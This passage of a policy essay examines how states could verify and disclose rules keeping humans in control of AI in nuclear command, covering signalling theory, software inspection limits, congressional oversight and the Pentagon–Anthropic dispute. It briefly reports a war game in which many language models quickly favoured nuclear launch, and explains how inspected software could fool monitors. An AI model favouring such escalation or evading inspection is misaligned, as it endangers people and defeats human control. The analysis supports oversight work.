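A rival who reads that another state keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons has to judge how likely the claim is to be true. Nobody has measured that likelihood, which was *p* in the calculation above. But political scientists have studied what makes claims between adversaries believable, and much of their work gives reason to doubt that claims about software would be believed.

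### Cheap talk, costly signals and verification

If a government only says that "a human will always decide," the statement is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker. A government with an automatic launch system could publish the same sentence, so a careful rival learns little from it.

A statement can change a rival's beliefs even if it is neither binding nor verifiable. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can fight, back down, arm, look for allies or strike first. Hostile statements are informative in this model because they may provoke one of the last three responses, which gives a state that is not serious a reason to keep quiet. This works less well for reassurance, since a promise of human control provokes nobody. A rival may learn more from a refusal to promise, although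 a state can have other reasons for silence, as Israel does.

A costly signal is a statement or act that others believe because it would put a heavy burden on an insincere party. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they would face consequences later, mainly from their own public, for breaking their word. They sink costs when they take on the burden at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and added instalment costs, which a state continues to bear after it makes a commitment, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start but can partly recover.

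A president could tie his hands by making the promise in a televised speech. He could sink costs by paying for crews and staffed relay stations that automation would make unnecessary. He could take on instalment costs by admitting outside reviewers every year. A reducible cost might be simpler software that officers can follow, which costs more to build but may later save money on testing.

A public rule ties a president's hands only if somebody can discover that it was broken, and voters cannot punish a president for automating a step in a system they cannot see. Spending on crews is more visible, but it shows only that the crews exist, not that a launch depends on them.

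Verification means that someone other than the state that made the promise checks whether it is true. Other states can count missile silos by satellite, but to verify that "a human will always decide", an inspector would have to trace every path by which a launch order could arise, including wartime fallbacks. Seeing an officer at one console would not rule out a second path with no officer on it, and the promise also covers future wars, which an inspector cannot observe.

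### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspectors are best at monitoring things that are large and slow to build. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitors have long focused on the production of uranium and plutonium, which needs big installations or gives off detectable emissions. A weapon's final assembly can happen in a small laboratory and is much harder to observe. Software is even harder to observe, because a single setting may determine whether a launch system requires an officer's approval.

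Physical measurements have solved some difficult verification problems. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts built a radiation detector that could distinguish the two by their neutrons. Specialists on both sides could check its readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

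Software is also hard to verify because it can be copied. Inspectors who watch a state destroy a missile know that the missile is gone, but if they watch it delete a program, they can't know whether it kept other copies. The state could also show inspectors one version of the program and run another.

A state could change the program after the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint of the approved version would help detect this, but a computer has to calculate the fingerprint, and one that has been tampered with can report the approved fingerprint while running something else. Reading the code doesn't fully protect against hidden changes either. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the tool that translates readable code into machine instructions, can insert a hidden function that appears nowhere in the code an inspector reads.

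Inspection is also dangerous for the inspected state. To judge a learned model, an inspector would want to run it on thousands of inputs and preferably examine its parameters. An attacker needs the same access to find inputs that fool the model.

Even identifying the relevant software may be hard. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) points out that civilian models are cheap to adapt for military use, so it is difficult to tell why a state is developing or deploying them. An inspector who found a language model at a nuclear headquarters could not tell from the model alone whether it summarised weather reports or drafted strike options. AI in NC3 has both of the problems that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies. Monitors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology runs through the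 whole military.

### When openness costs too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to give inspectors enough access to remove the fear of secret cheating, because the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war. That fear is the usual explanation for why rivals don't reach deals, even though arms races are expensive and they should often prefer one. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating and secure enough that the monitoring side does not exploit what it learns.

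In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other tries to detect it. In the simplest version, the first state keeps to the deal if

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch a round that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is the cheater's gain from success compared with the punishment for getting caught, *k* is the cost of cheating, and *δ* is the weight states give to the next round. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

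Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 20, *k* is 0.5 and *δ* is close to 1. For a weapon that takes years to build, *λ* might be 0.1, and the deal holds if monitors have at least a 6% chance of catching each round of cheating. For a software change, *λ* might be 0.4, and monitors need at least a 58% chance. Suppose also that inspections that gave more than a 30% chance would reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use the information. The two states could then limit the weapon but not the software.

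Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and do not resemble anything civilian. They also expect limits to be harder where a state keeps other secrets close to the thing it has agreed to limit. In NC3, the software that inspectors would want to see also handles the routes and timing of launch orders.

The history of arms control between the world wars supports the theory. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but failed to limit armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting British guarantees. A nuclear power with an unreliable command network might refuse inspectors for a similar reason.

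Iraq had reasons to obstruct weapons inspections besides hiding weapons. The office responsible for hiding its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. When Iraq obstructed inspections of that office and of Saddam's palaces, senior American officials took this as evidence of banned weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A state's refusal today to let others inspect its launch software is equally poor evidence that the software launches weapons without a human decision.

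In the INF negotiations, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They settled for close monitoring of one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. For NC3, the equivalent would be a device that revealed only whether a program could launch weapons without human approval. No one has built one that rivals would trust. A neutral inspector could report only that same fact, but each side would worry that the other had infiltrated the inspector's staff, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

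The theory may be too pessimistic about human control. If a state gains so little from automating a decision that *λ* × *G* is less than *k*, the right side of the inequality is negative and the deal needs no monitoring. McGuire's view that the United States has little need to automate its chain of command would fit this case. The theory may also be too optimistic. In the model, successful cheating becomes public at once because the cheater wants to bargain from its new strength, but a state that quietly removed an officer's check might never tell anyone.

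### Knowing about a violation and keeping quiet

Intelligence agencies sometimes find out what inspectors cannot. But a state that detects a violation may be unable to announce it without revealing how it knows. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. It arises when publishing the evidence would help hold the violator to account but also let others adapt in ways that harm the publishing state.

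In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help to stop it, but they kept the information secret. Publishing evidence in the Cuban Missile Crisis had helped Kennedy to build support, but the director of the CIA wrote in March 1963 that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Carnegie and Carson report that in the former Yugoslavia, Germany's release of drone photographs prompted Serbian leaders to go back and destroy mass graves. A government can leave out the sensitive details, but then others have less reason to believe the accusation, since governments have motives to lie about their rivals.

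This problem would be severe for NC3. Suppose American analysts learned from an intercepted signal that a foreign command post could issue launch orders without an officer. If Washington published this, the other state would look for the tapped link and close it, and the United States might lose its best source of warning in a crisis.

One remedy is an international body that can examine secret evidence and publish only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing risky but critical to effective verification. No comparable body exists for AI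 in nuclear command. Even where the arrangement works, the states with the best spies choose which violators to expose.

States may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to sources. Carnegie and Carson show in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, using declassified American records, that officials hid violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules when they thought that they could not reverse the violation and that news of it would lead other states to break the rules too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) offers the less flattering explanation that Washington avoids calling out violations to protect the arms control process. Under either explanation, the absence of an accusation is weak evidence that a state is keeping its promise.

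### The attraction of claiming a machine

Some governments may not want their rivals to believe that a human controls the launch decision. Scholars often compare nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage.

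Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without explicitly threatening nuclear use. He then threatened to respond to either with at least one nuclear weapon, against targets in Britain and other European countries. Respondents read one of two versions of this threat. In the human version, he had ordered his military to carry it out. In the automated version, an AI system would launch the weapon as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed the threat in both versions.

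In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two nuclear threats. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the human version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20% compared with 10.9%), and they rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher.

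The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. For this experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read the milder wording. Each saw both nuclear threats, in random order.

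| MPs' average answer | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated | Automated compared with human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | +0.56 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.18, *p*-value about 0.04 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% | +1.61 points, not significant |

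The last column gives Schwartz and Horowitz's estimated differences, which do not exactly equal the differences between the averages. If the *p*-value is two-sided, the 95% interval for the 0.18 difference is about 0.01 to 0.35. By a simpler measure, MPs were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, with an interval of roughly 2 to 16 points. So MPs were slightly more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although they did not think the machine was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down.

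The respondents were MPs from one country reacting to an imagined crisis, and most MPs would have no direct part in such a decision. The scenario also involved an aggressor's threat, not a promise to retaliate. The most important limit here is that respondents knew from intelligence agencies that the automated system was on, while in reality they would have had to wonder whether it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubt could weaken the threat, but they leave its effect to future research.

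With those cautions, the results give a state some reason to claim automation that it lacks. The claim would be easy to make and hard for rivals to disprove. But rivals would have no better reason to believe it than to believe a promise of human control, and those who did believe it might prepare to strike first. A bluff also has to be public to work, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

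A more modest strategy is to leave the human-control rule vague. A leader who has promised only "human involvement" can still threaten an automatic launch later, which would be difficult after a clear promise that a human will decide. The experiments do not show whether this works, because the vague threat they used was vague about nuclear use, not about who or what would launch the weapon.

By the same reasoning, a clear promise is a little more believable. If automated threats bring bargaining power, a government that firmly rules them out gives some of it up, which is some evidence that it means what it says. Judging by the MPs, it gives up only a little. A government that broke its promise in secret would not regain this bargaining power, since a machine can't frighten people who don't know about it. The government would need some other motive for breaking the promise, such as ensuring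 retaliation after its leaders were dead.

### Evidence short of full inspection

States are unlikely to let rivals examine their launch software, so a state that wants others to believe its rule has to offer weaker evidence. The easiest to provide is a detailed description of procedure, which rivals can compare with exercises and equipment. A false claim that two officers review every missile warning would have to fit the staffing of every shift, the manuals and the timing of exercises. Even a claim that fits all of these could be false, because the officers could be at their desks while the software sends the warning without their review.

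Foreign officers could also watch an exercise in which the software reports an attack and the crew has to decide whether to believe it. If the host picks the scenario, a successful rejection proves only that the crew can reject that alarm. It would be more convincing to let the observers choose scenarios at random. If the two sides agreed on 50 simulated alarms and the software secretly bypassed the crew in 10 of them, observers who drew 10 of the 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one bypass. The exercise would still test the system only in its exercise settings, and wartime settings can differ, as they do under STRATCOM's two-action rule. Observers would also learn about the layout of the site and the speed of the crew.

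Test summaries would reveal less about the site. A government might announce that its software raised 40 false alarms in a simulation and that officers caught 38. A low number would suggest that the officers defer to the machine. But a rival would have to trust the government to report the result honestly, and might learn how often false data get through.

Reviewers with security clearances could read the rule and the full test results and publish only a conclusion, much as an international body does with secret intelligence. A state's own legislators can do this for its citizens, but a rival has little reason to trust them. Foreign reviewers would be more convincing to a rival, but admitting them would be more dangerous. The state could mislead either group by showing them a document written for their visit.

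### Committing to a secret text

Cryptography offers a partial answer to that last problem. A government can prove later that it had settled on a particular text by a particular date, without showing the text in the meantime. The method relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For two parts of the invented ban on AI in launch orders, the steps would be:

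1. Officials settle the text, *R*: "No AI system may originate or transmit a launch order. If the two checks do not agree within 40 seconds, a third officer repeats them."
2. They generate a random 256-bit number, *r*, and keep it secret with the text.
3. They join the two and calculate the digest, *c* = H(*r* ‖ *R*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. They publish *c* on a known date, and other governments keep copies.
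5. Years later, they publish *R* and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*.

Without the random number *r*, an analyst who suspected the wording could calculate the digest for a limit of one second, two seconds and so on, and would find a match at 40 seconds. Including *r* prevents this because the analyst would also have to guess its value, out of 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities.

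The digest also keeps the government from secretly changing the text later. If officials replaced "40" with "50", the digest would be completely different. To cheat, they would need to prepare two texts with the same digest before publishing it. With a sound function of this size, that takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer can make. However, a nuclear rule may stay secret for decades, and someone may find a flaw in the function during that time. The government could publish digests from two unrelated functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

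Officials can also give each part of a rule its own random number and digest, which would let them reveal the first sentence of the example immediately and keep the 40-second limit hidden. Such a partial release could mislead readers, since a hidden part might lift the ban when communications fail.

A matching digest proves that the text existed by the date of publication, but not that the rule was ever in force or that no later secret order replaced it. A government could commit to two contradictory rules and reveal only the more flattering one. A numbered public register, with one entry for each subject and a deadline for opening every entry, would make this harder, because an entry that stayed closed would arouse suspicion.

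The digest also does not show that anyone obeyed the rule. A cleared reviewer could use it to check that the government had fixed the document years earlier rather than writing it for the visit. The reviewer would still need other evidence, such as logs or interviews with crews, to find out whether the third officer had ever repeated the checks.

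## Disclosure inside a state

Some people inside a state can read its rules for AI in NC3, even though foreign inspectors may never do so. In the United States, legislators, auditors and invited experts have access to classified documents, while citizens and journalists must rely on unclassified ones and leaks.

| Channel | Who learns something | How secret it can be | What they can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
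| Reports and briefings to Congress | Defence committees and cleared staff | Top Secret | Change the law or withhold money |
| Closed hearings | Committee members and cleared staff | Top Secret | Press officials for details |
| Open hearings | Anyone | Unclassified | Hold officials to their answers |
| Audits | Congress and the Pentagon, and the public if there is an edited version | Top Secret | Recommend repairs and check on them later |
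| Independent reviews | The secretary of defense, and often Congress | Top Secret | Recommend changes |
| Freedom of information requests | The requester, then anyone | Unclassified or declassified | Publish the text, or sue for more of it |
| Statements to the press | Anyone | Unclassified | Quote them |
| Leaks | Anyone, including rivals | Any level | Ask officials to explain |

### What Congress can order

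By 15 March each year, the secretary of defense must brief the defence committees on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. According to the statute's text on the government site govinfo, the president must also make sure Congress has certain reports 60 days before he changes that strategy as a result of a posture review.

The duty to brief is loosely worded. An AI model that ranked strike options would affect the "options" in the briefing, but the secretary could describe them without explaining how software had produced them, so a member of Congress would have to know enough to ask. A briefing may also leave few written records for anyone to request later.

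A separate periodic report covers the nuclear command and control system, along with warheads and delivery systems. The House Armed Services Committee has drafted a section for fiscal year 2027 that calls for the report every four years. The Senate committee would keep it every two years until 2033 and add a budget estimate for the whole modernisation programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). AI is changing so fast that a model could enter service and be replaced between two reports on the House's schedule.

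Congress can be much more demanding when it distrusts the Pentagon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Air Force to report progress on the B-21 bomber in six-month steps. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, must judge whether the report is good enough. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would also apply financial pressure by holding back 15% of the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives an overdue plan for maintaining old missiles. Congress could use the same tools for AI in NC3. It could require a list of every function that uses a learned model and the officer who must approve its output, and have its auditors check the list.

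### The bill against autonomous launch

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control". AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* reports 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors. ExecutiveGov described the bill as a way to write the 2022 posture review's promise into law. But the bill's ban covered only the launch, while the promise also covers the information that reaches the president.

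Markey's bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The same Congress enacted Section 1638, which contains a recommendation instead of the prohibition the bill proposed.

The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, did little to fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. One creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI, and another calls for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) of the act's main nuclear provisions covers missile numbers, a new cruise missile and warhead production, but not AI in NC3. The general AI rules might apply to a model in a warning centre, but outsiders could not easily find out whether they do.

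In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces the idea to the 2023 bill. Unlike Section 1638, this ban would be binding. It would still allow software to score missile warnings or draft the president's options, since neither is a decision to launch.

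Individual senators had proposed other versions. A one-page summary of Senator Slotkin's bill, *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), describes a similar ban on AI launching or detonating nuclear weapons. According to congress.wiki's online summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill pairs unclassified notices to Congress with classified annexes, so key details could stay classified. Senator Gillibrand's bill goes furthest. Liang reports that it would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and the bill's text (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) lists any use "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" among high-consequence applications. This wording would cover warning and decision support, which most public promises leave out. The committee did not adopt the ban on targeting.

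The committee's ban was still only a proposal in mid-November. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The House bill's provisions on autonomous weapons and AI mainly require the Pentagon to update its own policy. Senate Democrats had blocked debate a week earlier over military action against Iran and the size of the budget. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain because Democrats were about to take over both chambers. If the outgoing Congress does not finish the act, the new one will have to start again in January 2027.

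The text of a bill is public even if the bill fails, so readers can see which uses legislators were willing to forbid. They can't see why the committee left out the ban on targeting. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* notes that senators wrote the draft in a week of closed sessions and then published a summary.

### Open and closed hearings

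At an open hearing on 3 March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal review of nuclear policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, he argued that the first Trump administration's 2018 review was sufficient. That review is four years older than the promise to keep a human in the loop, so his answer left some doubt about whether the promise still stood, until the administration repeated it in its national report that spring. Senators can ask for clarification of a public answer like Colby's, and anyone can quote it back to him.

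Officials can give far more detail in closed sessions, where a senator might ask which warning systems use AI and how often officers overrule them. Members of Congress need no security vetting, because their office entitles them to classified information. But in practice, the executive branch has a lot of influence over who sees the most restricted material, such as NC2-ESI.

Members of Congress who learn something alarming have few ways to tell the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member who disclosed a launch procedure this way would probably lose access to classified information and the trust of colleagues, and might do real damage.

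### Auditors

Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has shown that outsiders can learn about weaknesses in nuclear command without learning how to attack it. In 1981 it published *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The report disclosed that the warning centre had lacked a separate place to test software, which helps to explain how a training tape ended up in a live computer. In 2016 GAO reported that a system for coordinating nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force has since replaced the disks.

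GAO also published short updates on NC3 modernisation in 2015 and 2017, mostly about how the Air Force oversaw its programmes and how they were progressing. Auditors are good at establishing whether a project is late or over budget, because the Pentagon sets dates and costs to measure it against. An audit of AI would need a similar standard, such as a rule on how many false alarms a model may raise. Auditors can test a model against a Pentagon rule even if the rule is secret. If there is no rule, they can report that, but they can't easily decide for themselves what the limit should be.

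The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can investigate how officers follow a rule. The secretary of defense can stop an investigation that touches sensitive operational plans, but Congress must then be told. Either way, the public may learn almost nothing. The December 2025 advisory that began with a classified annex, for example, is publicly known only by its number.

### The failsafe review

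In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the secretary of defense to set up an independent advisory committee for a broader review, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the aim was to find better safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The Biden administration announced the committee's review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

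In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead a similar committee. It identified improvements that the government later made.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose co-chair Sam Nunn had supported the Kirkpatrick review as a senator, wanted the new reviewers to draw on scientists and companies as well as officials. It also asked Congress to follow the review's progress and results. Outsiders can read the mandate and aims, but no unclassified account of the findings appears to be available. The review's legal form makes this unsurprising, because American law requires a federal advisory committee to have a public charter but lets officials close meetings on classified subjects.

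It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers considered AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and its example of a new danger is cyber threats. Reviewers who began with those concerns might have missed the problems of generative models or spotted them early.

### Requests and leaks

The Strategic Command instructions on testing and missile warning became public through freedom of information requests. These requests can be slow, and they are useful mainly to people who know that a document exists. Agencies also sometimes withhold material that is not secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, blacked out the entire summary of a study on the ageing of plutonium, even though Congress had ordered the study and the summary was unclassified. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA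 Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) published the blacked-out pages in July.

The full text came out the following month. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argued that the findings cast doubt on the agency's case for urgently making new weapon cores. The group is a critic of that programme and can be expected to favour this interpretation, but readers could now check it against the study, which was impossible in July. The summary does not concern NC3, but an unclassified study of AI in missile warning could easily be treated the same way.

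Leaks are faster, but the leaker decides what comes out and when. Defense Daily's *Final Nuke Posture Review Coming in Early February, Pentagon Spox Says* noted that a draft of the 2018 posture review leaked that January, a few weeks before the official release. Readers gained time to prepare their objections, but would have seen the policy anyway. The leak of the 2026 targeting doctrine was more valuable because the Pentagon had not planned to publish it. Leaks are a poor basis for oversight, since a leaked page may be out of date or missing its exceptions, and a rival can read it too.

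### What the Pentagon told the Washington Post

The Pentagon's best-known recent statement on AI and nuclear weapons came out of a contract dispute. In late 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, became the first major AI laboratory to agree to work on classified American military networks. It ruled out the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

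A defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The Post's original report is also available as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

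Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even the date is in doubt, since the Post placed the meeting in January and *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) placed the exchange in early December. The question was also about stopping a missile, which is very different from launching one, though the wider dispute did include launching. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology to fire weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement. Anthropic argued publicly that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

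The Post asked the Pentagon whether it still stood by the American promise on nuclear weapons. An unnamed senior defence official replied that the policy was still to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI".

This was useful to know at the time because the administration had not published a nuclear policy of its own, and Colby's remark about the 2018 review came only days later. The second sentence also deals with plans, which published rules usually don't cover. An official who gave a false answer would risk embarrassment if a document leaked.

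However, the statement works poorly as a rule. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 posture review and the national report of spring 2026 also cover informing the president and carrying out his order. Someone who read only the newspaper could have concluded that the United States had narrowed its promise. The official cited no document, so nobody could look up the policy or notice a change in its wording. The official was also anonymous, so a senator could not call a hearing witness to explain the statement. "Under consideration" describes only the moment when the official spoke, and the government could have begun considering a proposal the next week.

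Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the Post that having a human in the loop was not enough, because AI might strongly influence that person's decision. He was responding to a war game at King's College London in which many leading language models had quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's answer did not address this influence.

The contract dispute may have revealed more than the official did, because it showed the public that the Pentagon wanted the law, rather than its suppliers, to set the limits on military AI. No American statute appears to expressly forbid a machine from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, so "any lawful use" would give a supplier little protection on this point beyond the Pentagon's own policy. The Senate committee's ban would change that. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026),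 links the committee's draft to the dispute.

### Britain, Russia and China

British legislators can question ministers in public, but they have much less access to secrets than American legislators. Members of the House of Commons Defence Committee sometimes get private briefings, though they have no general right to read classified papers. A separate committee reads secret material, but it oversees the intelligence agencies rather than nuclear command. Parliament also receives a yearly update on the nuclear deterrent, which is mostly about submarines, warheads and money.

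A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 openly questioning officials, scientists and campaigners about AI in weapon systems. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee accepted that AI might improve early warning and protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against hackers. It worried more about attackers corrupting a model's training data and about leaders having less time to think. It recommended that Britain lead international efforts to ban AI from NC3.

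By convention, British governments answer committee reports in writing. In its February 2024 reply, the government did not adopt the committee's proposed ban and repeated its promise of human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That phrase leaves room for AI in the systems the committee wanted to keep it out of. The inquiry could not establish whether Britain already used AI there. But the government had to respond publicly to a specific proposal, and its answer suggests that it wants to keep the option of using AI.

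Russia's law on state secrets gives members of parliament access to secret information without the usual vetting, but in practice officials still control what they see. Parliament votes on a budget with large secret sections. President Putin approved the nuclear policies of 2020 and 2024 by decree. No parliamentary committee is known to have questioned officials publicly about AI in nuclear command.

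Private researchers take serious risks. Igor Sutyagin, who contributed to a reference book on Russian nuclear forces, was arrested in 1999. In 2004, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for treason, although he insisted he had used only open sources.

In China, the constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The commission does not give the legislature a public annual report, as the government and the highest court do. Delegates approve a total for defence spending with very little detail. There is no sign that they can see or change a rule on AI in nuclear command. Xi Jinping, who sets any such rule as chairman of the commission, also leads the ruling party, so the people best placed to check the rule work for him.

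### Can secret oversight replace publication?

Supporters of secret oversight can point out that cleared overseers see the real rule. The public might get one sentence about human control, while a senator in a closed hearing can read the exceptions, ask about the 40-second limit in the invented example, and cut the budget if the answer is bad. Officials also have more reason to admit a failure when a rival can't hear them. The Kirkpatrick review led to better safeguards without its members having to publish the weaknesses first. This argument is strong for fallback routes and thresholds, because publishing them could cause the failure that oversight is supposed to prevent.

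However, the system depends on overseers asking good questions, and few of them know much about machine learning. Inside the government, experts on nuclear weapons and experts on AI tend to work in different offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that coordinates the arsenal, lacks members who specialise in AI. The paper proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the council, and testing models with operators who are tired or under pressure. Those changes would improve secret oversight without publishing anything, but they would still leave out most of the people who study how AI systems fail.

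Overseers can also know about a problem but be unable to fix it. Senator Ron Wyden learned in classified briefings how the government was using the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records. In 2011 he warned that people would be stunned if they knew, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. Most of Congress did not act until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. The comparison with nuclear command is imperfect, since phone records affect citizens directly and a launch procedure is more useful to an enemy, but the case shows that a well-informed minority on a committee may need public pressure to win. Critics of launch-on-warning inside the government were in a similar position for decades.

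Secret oversight also does little to reassure a rival, so the best model may be a review that works in secret but publishes its findings. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with access to secret data to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. That December they published an unclassified report that named particular weapons that needed safer designs but left out details that would have helped someone build or set off a bomb. A similar panel on AI could read every classified rule, test the models, and publish which functions use AI, where a person must approve the result, and whether the rules have exceptions in wartime. The Pentagon would probably object most to disclosing whether there are wartime exceptions, but citizens would learn more from a single sentence about this than from a general assurance that a human remains in the loop.

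## Disclosure between states

Foreign governments have none of the powers that Congress has over the Pentagon, so they learn about another state's rules for AI in NC3 only through spying or when that state decides to tell them. States have five main channels for disclosure, and none of them obliges a nuclear-armed state to explain how it uses AI.

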